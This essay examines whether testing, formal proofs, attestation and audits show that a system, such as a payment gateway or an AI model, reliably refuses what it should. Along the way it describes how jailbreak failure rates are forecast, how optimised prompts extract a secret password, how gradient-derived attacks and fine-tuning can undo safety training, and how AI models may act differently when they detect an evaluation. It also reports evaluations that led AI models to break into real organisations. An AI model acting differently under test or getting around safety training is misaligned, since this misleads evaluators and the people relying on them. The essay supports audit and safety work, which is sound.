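Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information, using Claude models from 2024. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was still about a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of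 the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, the method predicted whether some query would succeed more than half the time, and was correct in 75 per cent of cases. Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, because many small chances add up.

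They assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from a thousand queries to a billion would go far beyond what they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One likely reason the earlier results differ is that Jones and colleagues generated each set of queries from a single instruction, while real prompts are more varied.

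Schwarzer and Niekum show how variety among prompts can mislead a forecast, using an experiment where a model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, so the line fitted to it described only the milder attempts, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. No forecasting method can predict the effect of a kind of attack missing from its test set if the common prompts carry little information about it.

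They therefore propose training the model until its highest scores follow the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changed the model very little reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They caution that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk, since a model might learn to begin its answer politely and misbehave later. When they separately checked longer answers in the password experiment, the trained models never leaked the password.

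*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes another approach and reports reliable forecasts after splitting 7,725 queries into 30 per cent for testing and 70 per cent for later use. Forecasting is much easier in this setup because the later set is only about 2.3 times as large as the test set. The queries were also paraphrases of 309 originals, so the two sets may have contained versions of the same request.

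Other researchers try to measure rare failures directly. OpenAI estimates how common a behaviour is by simulating deployment with realistic prompts, which comes close to sampling from an operational profile. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that the simulation loses precision for sufficiently rare behaviours. Importance sampling concentrates on inputs likely to cause failures, then corrects for oversampling them. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one version of it often finds no triggering input for the rarest behaviours and so estimates their probability as zero.

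*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses partly written answers at intervals and devotes more of the sampling to those that seem to be heading towards the unwanted behaviour. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling. The method samples answers to given prompts, so estimating the failure rate in real use still requires prompts that represent that use.

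## What proof adds, and where it stops

A proof about the program covers every run, so it can rule out an override that makes the payment gateway pay on the fortieth attempt, which no finite set of tests from outside can do. The argument for the gateway's inductive invariant was a small proof of this kind. It represents the amount with a variable, so it holds for every possible amount. If the gateway contained the override, the proof would fail at the step where the gateway pays after 39 refusals and no approval, because nobody could show that this step preserves the rule that every payment matches what Weiss approved.

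In a machine-checked proof, a person writes a definition of the system, a theorem about it and the steps of the argument in a language such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq). A small program called the kernel then checks every step. Readers of a long proof on paper sometimes overlook a gap, but a working kernel rejects it. The theorem then holds for every run of the system as defined, but that definition is a model, usually much shorter than the program it describes.

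### Three limits

A proof can fall short of what the owners want to know in three ways.

A proved property may be weaker than the one people meant to prove. For example, a proof that no payment leaves the gateway without an approval still holds if the gateway keeps the approval after Rao edits the amount. Likewise, both properties that Certora proved for Balancer's pools can hold while a pool loses money.

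The model may differ from the program. Lean's natural numbers have no largest value, so a total of the day's payments modelled in Lean never wraps around to zero. A proof that the total stays within 50,000 euros would hold for that model. But if the real gateway counted cents in 32 bits, it would still release 42,949,700 euros, because its total would wrap around to about 27 euros.

A proof may not hold for the running system if its trusted base fails. The trusted base is everything the proof assumes will work correctly, including the kernel, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and, for the gateway, the clock. For example, a proof that the gateway refuses old approvals doesn't help if an administrator can set the clock back a day.

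### Amazon's Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing permissions. A developer writes policies separately from the application, and the application calls Cedar's authoriser to check whether a given person may take a given action on a given resource. In a sample application for task lists, one policy permits people to do anything with lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists.

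Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how a team, mostly at Amazon Web Services, wrote the core of Cedar twice. One version is a model in Lean, and the other is the production program, written in Rust. The model's central rule is short enough to give in full:

```
permits = the "permit" policies that the request satisfies
forbids = the "forbid" policies that the request satisfies
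if forbids is empty and permits is not empty: allow
otherwise: deny
```

They proved seven properties of the model:

1. If a request satisfies any forbid policy, Cedar denies it.
2. If a request satisfies no permit policy, Cedar denies it.
3. If Cedar allows a request, the request satisfied some permit policy.
4. The order of the policies, and any duplicates, make no difference to the decision.
5. Cedar can save time by evaluating only the policies relevant to a request, and the decision stays the same.
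6. If Cedar's validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy never causes a type error, such as a reference to an attribute that doesn't exist.
7. Every function finishes.

These guarantees are useful, and they cover every policy and request that anyone could write in the language. But all seven would also hold if the authoriser refused every request. The definition excludes such an authoriser because it requires Cedar to allow any request that satisfies a permit policy and no forbid policy. That requirement is the counterpart of a permitted control, and anyone relying on the theorems should check that it is there too.

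The first theorem also depends on what "satisfies" means. Suppose a developer writes a forbid policy that refers to `pwner` where the attribute is called `owner`. Evaluating the policy causes an error, and Cedar ignores policies with errors, so a request that the policy was meant to stop will go through if some permit policy applies. The theorem is still true, because the request never satisfied the broken policy. The sixth theorem closes this gap, but only for developers who run the validator and whose requests have the form they declared to it.

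### Testing the program against the model

The theorems are about the Lean model, but applications run the Rust program. Disselkoen and colleagues considered turning the Lean code into C and deploying that, which would have removed the difference. They decided against it because few engineers know Lean and generated C is hard to debug. They also judged that tools for proving theorems directly about Rust programs were not yet good enough.

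The team chose differential testing instead. A generator produces policies, data and requests, and both versions process them. The test reports any differences in their results, with the model serving as the oracle. In 2024 the team ran each test for six hours a day, generating millions of inputs for most tests.

Most of the difficulty was in the generator. Policies and data generated independently seldom fit together, so the tests would mainly have exercised error-handling code. The team instead generated a description of the data first, then data and policies to match it. Even so, in a typical run 35.5 per cent of the conditions in the policies were just "true" or "false". Another generator cut this to 9.7 per cent.

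Where the team had no model, or no proof yet, it ran property-based tests on the Rust code. Each method found faults:

| Method | Faults found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting the proofs | 4 | The validator never finished on certain inputs |
| Comparing the program with the model | 10 | The program accepted octal numbers in internet addresses and the model did not |
| Property-based tests of the program | 11 | The formatter dropped some comments |

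The octal example could matter for permissions because some programs read "010" in an address as ten and others as eight, so a policy that admits certain addresses might admit the wrong ones. In another of the ten disagreements, the model wrongly rejected a valid address. In a third, the two versions measured text length in different units, and the team dropped the feature before releasing it.

The team also lists nine faults that its random tests missed. One is the validator that never finished, which the team found only when it tried to prove that every function finishes. The inputs that trigger this fault are so rare that testing would probably not have found it. Several others were in the parser, which reads a policy's text. The parser makes up about a quarter of the production code and has no Lean model, and the generators produced only well-formed policies.

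The most serious mistake for access control was in the Rust version of `in`, the operator that checks whether somebody belongs to a group. The sample policy about interns depends on this operator. If the program wrongly decides that an intern isn't in the interns' group, the forbid policy doesn't apply, and the theorem that forbid overrides permit gives no protection. The model was right, but millions of random inputs did not expose the difference between it and the program. The tests make it likely that the program agrees with the model on the kinds of input they generate, but the proof still applies only to the model.

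Cedar, which is still in active use, is an example of this approach. In August 2026 its public repositories included the Lean specification and testing framework alongside the production code. The risk from a fault in Lean's proof-checking kernel looks small. Lean's *Test "cedar"*, part of a comparison of proof checkers, lists at least six that accept the exported Cedar proofs, which run to 15.9 million lines.

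The theorems don't cover whether a company wrote the right policies, but Cedar offers some help with that. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, presents a compiler that turns policies into formulas for an automatic solver. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that a developer can use the compiler to prove that a rewritten set of policies authorises exactly the same requests as the old one. A company could also compare its policies with a simpler set it trusts.

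Cedar only answers questions, however. An application can still fail to ask, or can ask and ignore the answer.

### Mashin and the predicate gov_safe

Mashin is a system for running AI workflows, and its proofs concern the part that Cedar leaves to the application. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) reports 454 theorems checked in Rocq. Alan McCann, the sole author, works at Mashin, Inc., which builds the system.

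The number of theorems is a poor guide to what they establish. The paper's breakdown adds up to 548 theorems in 32 modules, not 454 in 36, and Mashin's public repository gives the same totals as the breakdown. The discrepancy doesn't make any theorem false. McCann classes only 30 of the proofs as core results, and even fewer matter here.

A program in Mashin can't act on the outside world directly. It produces directives, such as a request to call a language model, write a file or contact a website. An operator called G processes each one:

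```
for each directive:
    run four checks in turn, stopping at the first "no"
    if all four answer "yes":
        carry out the directive
        run three further steps, including a record for the log
    otherwise:
        loop forever, doing nothing
```

The main theorem is that every program run through G satisfies a condition called `gov_safe`. McCann defines it with a flag that starts as false. Section 3.1 of the paper gives these rules, here put into words:

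| Next event in the run | When the run counts as safe |
|---|---|
| The program finishes | Always |
| An internal step | If the rest of the run is safe |
| A governance check | If the rest is safe with the flag set to true, whatever the check answers |
| Input or output | Only if the flag is true and the rest is safe with the flag still true |

McCann shows that the condition rules something out by separately proving that a run is unsafe if it writes a file before any check has taken place. But any check sets the flag, even one that refuses the action, and nothing ever sets it back to false. On this reading, a run is safe even if a payment goes out after the first check refuses it, or if a thousand payments follow a single check at the start.

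One way to test the reading is to damage the operator, as in mutation testing, by deleting the "if" from G. The damaged operator runs the checks and then carries out the directive regardless of their results. Every directive still begins with a check, so the flag is true before any input or output. The damaged operator therefore satisfies `gov_safe` for every program, and the main theorem would still hold for it. By itself, the theorem establishes that nothing happens before the first check, but not that a refusal stops anything.

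Two other things support the claim that Mashin is designed to refuse. The first is the construction of G, which loops forever when a check fails. G is only a few lines long, so a reader can check this by eye, but `gov_safe` doesn't guarantee it for every program. The second is Theorem 9.2, which concerns a separate model of the interpreter that processes directives. It states that when the model denies a directive, no input or output occurs.

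McCann's other papers mostly support this reading. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) prints the same rule for input and output and explains that "governance events grant permission". *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) prints a stricter definition, in which only a "yes" sets the flag and each input or output clears it. The damaged operator would fail that version, but so would the real one whenever carrying out a directive takes two input or output steps in a row, since the first would clear the flag. The main theorem covers every way of carrying out directives, and McCann explicitly allows several such steps. Rocq therefore probably checked the looser definition, and the published source code should settle this.

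A later paper, *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026), states the property that owners would want. Under its Theorem 2.6, an effect can occur only if the policy returned "allow" for it and the log contains the decision. This theorem would not hold for the damaged operator. McCann credits the machine-checked version to a module that isn't named in the earlier paper's table, though the table lists only 32 of the 36 modules that paper reports. This theorem and its source code are the place to start for anyone who wants to rely on Mashin's proofs.

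None of these results depends on the checks being sensible. Every theorem would still hold if all four always returned "yes". McCann uses such checks to prove that a program whose directives all pass gives the same result with G as without it. This theorem serves as a permitted control, and it rules out an operator that refuses everything.

### The 188th input

To connect the model with the running system, McCann translated the Rocq specification into a 148-line reference interpreter and compared its decisions with the system's on random inputs. McCann tested seven properties on 10,000 inputs each, including that both versions allow and deny the same directives.

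On the 188th input, the specification and the runtime gave different results. A program with the necessary permission asked to run a command, which the specification allowed and the runtime refused. The runtime checked for a permission called `compute.exec`, but its list of permissions contained only `compute.code.execute`. Unit tests had missed this because each part worked correctly alone. Adding the missing entry fixed it, and the comparison has found no disagreement since.

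This was a real fault, and finding it supports the method. But the system had wrongly refused an authorised command, and a single test that sent such a command through the whole system would also have found the fault. The discovery is therefore weaker evidence that the tests would catch the system accepting a command it should refuse.

Trying every case would be better than sampling. The specification has 14 kinds of directive and eight permissions, and McCann gives six levels of trust. If a decision depends only on these, there are 14 × 6 × 2<sup>8</sup> = 21,504 cases. Drawing 10,000 of them uniformly at random would cover only about 37 per cent. The same paper does report comparing code generated from the Rocq proofs with the ordinary version on every combination of trust and permissions.

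It is less clear what the random tests compared. In section 9.3, McCann describes comparing the reference interpreter with the production runtime, which runs on a virtual machine called BEAM. In the limitations section, McCann describes comparing the Rocq model with the reference interpreter, "not the BEAM runtime directly". The 188th input fits section 9.3, since the fault was in the runtime's list. Perhaps "runtime" means the permission-checking code in one passage and the whole deployed system in the other. A customer would need to know which comparison was made, because if it was the one in the limitations section, much of the production system has no tests against the model.

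McCann also goes too far in claiming the same standard of evidence as seL4, an operating-system kernel, and s2n, Amazon's encryption library. Disselkoen and colleagues list seL4 among formally verified software, and McCann's related work section describes seL4's tested specification as an intermediate step towards full verification. McCann also mentions automated reasoning about s2n's C code. The random testing of Mashin's runtime is closer to what the Cedar team did.

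McCann lists the trusted base: Rocq's kernel, two libraries, a runtime that faithfully follows the model, and the absence of effects outside the model, such as hardware faults. The biggest assumption is that the runtime is faithful. Part of the runtime is code generated from the Rocq development, but McCann notes that the bridge to this code is unverified and that the system falls back on ordinary code if the generated code is unavailable. The proofs about tamper-evident logs also assume that different records always have different hashes. No real hash function guarantees this, since there are more possible records than hashes of a fixed length.

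### Reading a claim of "verified governance"

A reader first needs the theorem and the definitions of its terms, and can then try to invent a bad system that satisfies it. For example, the theorem might still hold if the system refused everything, ignored the results of its checks, or checked once and then acted without restriction. Readers can test for this without knowing Lean or Rocq if the definitions are put into words, and this test was enough to find the gap in `gov_safe`.

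The supplier should also be able to name the program the model describes and explain what connects the two. A proof about the program's own code is the strongest connection, and code generated from the model comes next, provided the generator and the surrounding code work. If the connection is random testing, the reader needs to know which component the testers ran, how they generated the inputs, and which parts have no model. The reader should check the assumptions just as carefully, especially any that take for granted the guarantee the customer wants, such as "the runtime is faithful" or "the application always asks".

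Rerunning the proofs takes about three minutes for Cedar and 45 seconds for Mashin, according to their developers. A successful rerun confirms only that the theorems follow from the definitions, so somebody who didn't write the definitions should also compare them with the rule the owners meant to enforce.

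## Whether the system tested is the system in use

Tests and proofs describe the system that somebody examined. To rely on them, the payment gateway's owners have to assume that the same system is now paying their suppliers. This assumption can fail in four ways. The live server may run a different version of the program, or the same version with different settings. The system may behave differently when someone is testing it. If one of its components is a language model, even an identical copy may not repeat the answers it gave in the test.

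### Matching versions

Developers write source code, and a build turns it into the program file that a computer runs. An auditor may have read one version of the source, while the testers ran a file built from another and the live server runs a third. Three techniques help to detect this, all of them based on comparing hashes:

| Technique | What it ties together |
|---|---|
| Reproducible build | The source code and the program file |
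| Signed test record | The program file and the test results |
| Remote attestation | The program file and the machine running it |

According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the file bit for bit. Many builds fail this test for trivial reasons, such as writing the time of the build into the file. Suppose an auditor reads the gateway's source code and finds no code that triggers an override on the fortieth attempt. If she builds the program herself and her file has the same hash as the supplier's, she knows the supplier's file came from the code she read. She still has to trust the compiler, because everyone who uses the same faulty compiler will get the same faulty file.

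At least one large project now requires reproducible builds. In May 2026, the release team of Debian, a free operating system, began blocking new packages that can't be reproduced and existing packages that stop being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers added in a follow-up that the team expects some exceptions.

The *Statement layer specification* from in-toto defines a format for signed statements about software that identify each file by its hash. The in-toto test-result record has fields for the overall result, the configuration, and the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning. It doesn't list tests that were inconclusive or never ran, so a reader needs the full suite to notice that one is missing. SLSA's *Verification summary* describes a shorter record of who checked a file against a policy, when they checked it, and whether it passed. It also includes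 a hash of the policy, so a supplier can't later claim that the file passed a stricter one.

A signature shows who made a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may have been wrong or dishonest. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies this to AI agents' logs of their own actions. Every field in such a log comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt, so the log can be complete and correctly signed even if somebody has disabled a safety filter.

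Remote attestation therefore relies on hardware. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the usual architecture. When a machine starts, code in read-only memory measures the next program, typically by hashing it, before starting it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system and possibly the application. A protected component signs the measurements, and a verifier compares them with a list of approved values. Whoever depends on the machine then decides how to act on the result. In one of the RFC's examples, a bank's system refuses to deal with any machine not known to be in a good state. The gateway's bank could likewise refuse payment instructions if the gateway's hash differed from the one in the test record.

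In a small trial, Sokolov tied an agent's log to the state of its machine. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the security chip signs it together with a hash of the logged outcome and the machine's measurements.

| Situation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Approved software, fresh random number | Attested |
| A changed measurement, representing a different AI model | Contested |
| An old signature sent in reply to a new random number | Expired |
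| A forged outcome presented with a genuine signature | Rejected |

All four verdicts were as intended, but the trial used a software emulation of the chip and a hash in place of a model. It shows that the protocol can work, which is all Sokolov claims.

Attestation also has limits on real hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that a system "was launched with the approved software state". An attacker who takes control of the program after launch may leave the launch measurements unchanged. The evidence also depends on the design of the protected hardware, an up-to-date list of approved values and trust in the manufacturer.

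*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from the test to later use. An auditor's benchmark runs against an AI model inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer. The enclave publishes a signed statement that links hashes of the model, the test code and the test data to the score. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that it has loaded a model with the same hash, and signs a statement linking the model, prompt, reply and score. This would catch a company that had deployed the wrong model, whether by accident or on purpose.

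The prototype was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor, a ratio of about 48. The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with graphics processors that support enclaves.

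Their design also deliberately allows the audited model to differ from the deployed one. Because large models may not fit in an enclave, a company can have a compressed copy audited and deploy the original. A signed statement proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In their trial, a compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of a set of exam questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9 per cent, partly because the two runs allowed different amounts of text. Customers would need separate evidence that the original refuses what the copy refused.

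### The same program with different settings

Even if the gateway's source, test record and live server all show the same hash, the live configuration file may set the daily limit to 500,000 euros instead of 50,000. Or a developer investigating a complaint may have switched off the comparison between the payment and the approval and forgotten to switch it back on. The code for the rule is present and correct in both cases, so reading it would not reveal the problem. Dong and Chen's auditing system had the same weakness, because a refusal was binding only if the operator had switched on a setting in the code repository.

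Attestation can also cover settings, and Birkholz and colleagues include configuration data among the evidence a machine may provide. But somebody has to choose which settings to measure. If the gateway reads its limit from a database after it starts, a measurement taken at launch won't include the limit or any later change an administrator makes to it. The gateway could instead record the settings it used with every decision, so that an auditor reading the trace would see "limit: 500,000" beside each payment.

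The owners can also test the live system at little risk. A clerk could ask it to release one cent, without approval, to another of the company's own accounts. If the money leaves, the system has a serious fault. The daily limit is harder to test this way because the day's total must first be close to the limit, so it is easier to read the stored value.

The test environment can be misconfigured too. If the test gateway is connected to the real bank, each forbidden payment it wrongly allows sends real money. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar isolation failure, disclosed in July 2026, in which misconfigured evaluations led AI models to break into real organisations.

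### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A system can also behave differently under test even when its software and settings are the same as in normal use. The best-known example is Volkswagen's diesel cars. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, stayed below a legal limit. The certification test ran the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust.

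The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team from West Virginia University to measure three cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Slides from the team's centre, CAFEE (2019), list the cars as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and put the project's funding at about $69,000. The researchers fitted each car with portable measuring equipment and drove it over five routes, including motorways, city streets and hills.

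ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that one car exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies both as Volkswagens. California's regulator also tested both cars in its laboratory, where they passed, averaging 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre over the certification cycle.

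The laboratory results were accurate and repeatable, varying by only a few thousandths of a gram per kilometre over two runs of one car and three of the other. More runs in the same laboratory would have made the averages more precise but would not have revealed the excess on the road. Regulators' routine checks of cars already in use had not revealed it either.

The BMW's results are a reason for caution in interpreting such a gap. It stayed at or below the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on rural hills. A car can emit more on steep roads because the test doesn't include them, even if the car doesn't respond to being tested. The Volkswagens exceeded the limit across the routes, including in the kinds of driving where the BMW did not. Even so, the measurements did not establish why the Volkswagens emitted more on the road than in the test. In September 2015, the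 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of using an illegal "defeat device", which made the emissions controls work less well on the road than in the test.

ICCT says the scandal cost Volkswagen over $34 billion and led most major car markets to greatly improve their enforcement. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. The European Union had relied on laboratory tests, but from 2017 it added an on-road test with portable equipment for new types of car. Both changes made the tests more like normal driving, and the American one also made them harder to predict.

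The rule of three bounds the gateway's failure rate only under test conditions. If the gateway behaves differently in use, even ten thousand passed tests don't bound its failure rate there.

Some AI models show awareness that they are being evaluated, and evaluators quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) worry that models change their behaviour to pass. This makes a refusal in a test weaker evidence that the model will refuse in use, because the test itself may have caused the refusal, though a failure is still good evidence that the model can fail. To rely on the passes, testers need some reason to think that the model either can't tell the test from real use or doesn't behave differently when it can.

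### Refusals by gates and by language models

The gateway's gate is a fixed program. Given the same request, stored data and time, it gives the same answer, so a refusal in the test is also a refusal tomorrow. Suppose the owners replaced the gate with a language model that reads each request and decides whether to pay. Much less would carry over from one run to the next:

| What changes | Fixed gate | Language model |
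|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the user repeats the request | Same answer | Possibly another answer, because the software usually chooses words partly at random |
| The wording | Same answer, because the gate reads only fields such as payee and amount | A new input, which may get another answer |
| The version | Developers can compare the old and new code, then rerun the affected tests | Nobody can read off from the new weights which refusals have changed |

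Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model on three set-ups, with 500 prompts for each benchmark. The share of toxic replies that the model should have refused to write was 2.4, 2.0 and 1.7 per cent, and they attribute the differences to the model's random choice of words. Such variation is normal for a language model, although testers would look for a fault if a fixed gate gave three different results on the same suite. A supplier who ran the suite three times and published only the best of these results would report a share nearly a third lower than in the worst run.

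Developers can make a model's choice of words repeatable, but Sokolov explains that fixing the random seed is not enough. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then produces slightly different totals, which can change a word. An auditor who wants to reproduce a recorded refusal exactly therefore also needs to hold the numerical software constant. Even an exact repetition shows only how that version of the model responds to that wording of the request.

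The result of testing a language model carries over to later use only as an estimated rate. If the model refused 98 per cent of improper requests in the test, the system's owners can expect roughly that rate in future, as long as they keep the same version and settings and receive a similar mix of requests. They can't conclude that it will refuse any particular request, even one it refused yesterday. After an update they have to measure the rate again. If they rent the model from another company, they also need that company to tell them about updates or let them stay on a fixed version.

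The owners can avoid much of this uncertainty by letting the model propose payments while a fixed gate decides which to allow. Tests of the gate remain valid when the supplier updates the model, because the gate applies the same five conditions whatever proposes the payment. This works only if every payment passes through the gate, and it doesn't help with rules that need judgement, such as a requirement that the approver knew enough.

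### Checks on the running system

These precautions will miss some mismatches, so it makes sense to check the live system as well. A runtime check examines real requests and results as they occur. For the gateway, a separate program could read the bank's statement every few minutes and look for a valid approval matching each payment.

This check doesn't depend on the test environment or on the inputs that testers thought of. It will find a payment without an approval if Rao's fortieth attempt triggers the hidden override, and a duplicate payment if the recovery job pays a supplier twice. But it finds these payments only after the money has left. A check that runs before payments reach the bank could stop them, though only some rules can be enforced this way.

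A runtime check detects only what it is programmed to look for, in the data it is given. If it compares amounts but not payees, Rao can still redirect an approved payment. If it reads the gate's log instead of the bank's statement, it will miss everything the recovery job sends. If it checks the day's total against the limit in the gateway's configuration file, it will accept a limit of 500,000 euros just as the gateway does.

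He and Yu (2026), in *Protocol-Driven Development*, propose combining runtime checks with tests before release. Their method is meant for programs that AI generates, where a company may replace the code often and wants the rules to last longer than any one version. The rules form a "protocol" with three kinds of invariant:

- structural ones, on the form of inputs and outputs;
- behavioural ones, on what the results must satisfy;
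- operational ones, on matters such as network access, memory and time.

A validator checks each new program against the protocol. If the program passes, the validator signs a record that identifies the exact program and protocol. Once the program is in use, a separate runtime layer checks as many of the same invariants as it can observe, and adds a signed entry to a ledger after each interval t:

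E<sub>t</sub> = H(E<sub>t−1</sub>, P, I<sub>v</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t</sub>, t)

H is a hash or signature, P the protocol, I<sub>v</sub> the deployed version, R<sub>t</sub> the observations and A<sub>t</sub> the verdict. Each entry includes the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. Each entry also includes the version, so a reader can tell which program the verdict concerns.

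In one example, a fraud-detection service is allowed to query a database only once per request. The service passes validation, but a later change in customer traffic causes it to query the database twice for some requests. The runtime layer records the violation and can slow or isolate those requests. An AI system may then use the record to write a repair, which must pass the validator before it replaces the old program.

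He and Yu acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the part of the protocol the runtime layer can observe, and they warn that poor sampling or heavy redaction can make the evidence misleading. Their definition of a successful interval has another gap, because it requires every observation in R<sub>t</sub> to satisfy the rules, which is automatically true when there are no observations. A runtime layer that had lost its connection to the gateway could therefore sign a vacuous pass every hour. Requiring every entry to state how many payments the layer examined would expose this, if somebody compared the count with the bank's statement. The owners could also occasionally feed the layer an invented payment with no approval, to confirm that it raises an alarm.

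The paper reports no prototype and no measurements. It does say how others should judge the method, by comparing it with development from written requirements alone and from requirements plus tests. The proposed measures include:

- how much programs generated from the same requirements differ in form, behaviour and use of resources;
- how often generated programs pass validation, and how many attempts it takes to get one that does;
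- whether one accepted program can replace another without disrupting the software that uses it;
- how much time and computing the validator and the runtime layer add;
- what share of violations, such as unauthorised network access or hidden file writes, the validator blocks before release and the runtime layer detects afterwards.

The last of these matters most for rules about refusal. He and Yu say it would count against their claims if programs that break the rules passed the validator about as often as they pass ordinary tests, or if violations were visible in the live system's data but missing from the ledger.

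## What outside auditors can establish, and on what terms

Most of the evidence so far comes from people testing systems they built themselves. A regulator, or a company thinking of buying the payment gateway, usually can't repeat those tests and has to rely on an outside auditor. What the auditor can establish depends on audit access, meaning what they may see, run and publish.

Debate about auditors' access to AI systems often starts from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024). As far as they could tell from public information, voluntary outside audits of the leading systems had mainly used black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and reads the outputs. They compare this with white-box access to a system's inner workings, and with "outside-the-box" access to source code, documents, training data and the developer's own findings.

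### Six kinds of access

The argument from "all tests passed" to "the system refuses what it should" had five premises. Each kind of access helps an auditor to check some of them and leaves others open:

| What the auditor gets | A premise it helps to check | A premise it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | The property is testable | The oracle is right |
| The supplier's test suite | The oracle is right | Untested cases behave like the tested ones |
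| A free choice of inputs | Untested cases behave like the tested ones, for inputs the auditor thinks of | The tested system is the one in use |
| Source code or model internals | The same, for inputs nobody thought of | The tested system is the one in use |
| Logs and staff | The specification says what its owners meant | Untested cases behave like the tested ones |
| The live system | The tested system is the one in use | The specification says what its owners meant |

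With only published results, an auditor can ask whether any behaviour would contradict the supplier's claim, and can check the arithmetic. Checking the arithmetic was enough to find the wrong totals in Microsoft's self-assessment. But a table of passes doesn't show whether the expected answers were right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that public information about leading AI systems rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company withheld bad results.

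An auditor who receives the gateway's test suite can rerun it and read the oracle, and will notice if the tests check only the gateway's message and never the bank balance. But the suite contains only the cases the supplier chose. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know the tests can change a model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

Letting the auditor choose the inputs removes that advantage. The auditor can edit the payee instead of the amount, or ask for release forty times in a row. But there are too many possible inputs to try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter, and Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding failures outside the usual test sets. Black-box access also prevents the auditor from testing components separately. Suppose a filter in front of an AI model blocks a request because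 it contains certain words. From outside, the auditor can't tell the filter's refusal from the model's, and so can't say whether the model would still refuse if somebody switched the filter off.

A later paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access, because such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Black-box testing also works whatever is inside the system, and it exposes fewer secrets. This is compatible with what Casper and colleagues argue, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. But the paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor queries the deployed system with its real settings, and the system doesn't behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars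 did.

Source code lets an auditor find the gateway's override without guessing how many refusals trigger it. A language model has no such readable rules, but white-box access still lets the auditor compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input or to the model's internal values would change the output. The auditor can use gradients to search for a failure instead of trying inputs blindly. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way on openly available models and then transferred. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further). A small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo some models' safety training, so fine-tuning can reveal abilities the model normally doesn't show.

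White-box access can help test rules that are checked by comparing two runs, such as a rule that a model must not adjust its answers to the user's politics. A black-box auditor can compare answers to conservative and liberal users, but only for the questions tried. An auditor with access to the internals can train a classifier to tell, from the values computed inside the model, which kind of user the model is talking to. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier the auditor trains can do this, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two differently. It isn't proof, since a better classifier might succeed, and they describe these methods as imperfect.

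Staff can explain what a rule was for. If the payments manager says that approvals lapse at the end of the working day, the auditor will see that the 24-hour limit in the specification is wrong, even if the gateway passes every test. Internal documents can reveal shortcuts in development and results that the company didn't publish. Logs show which settings the gateway used last month, but not how it would handle a kind of improper request it has never received.

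On the live system, the auditor can compare the program's hash with the one in the test record, read the actual daily limit and match payments against the bank's statement. These checks would not show whether the limit was too high.

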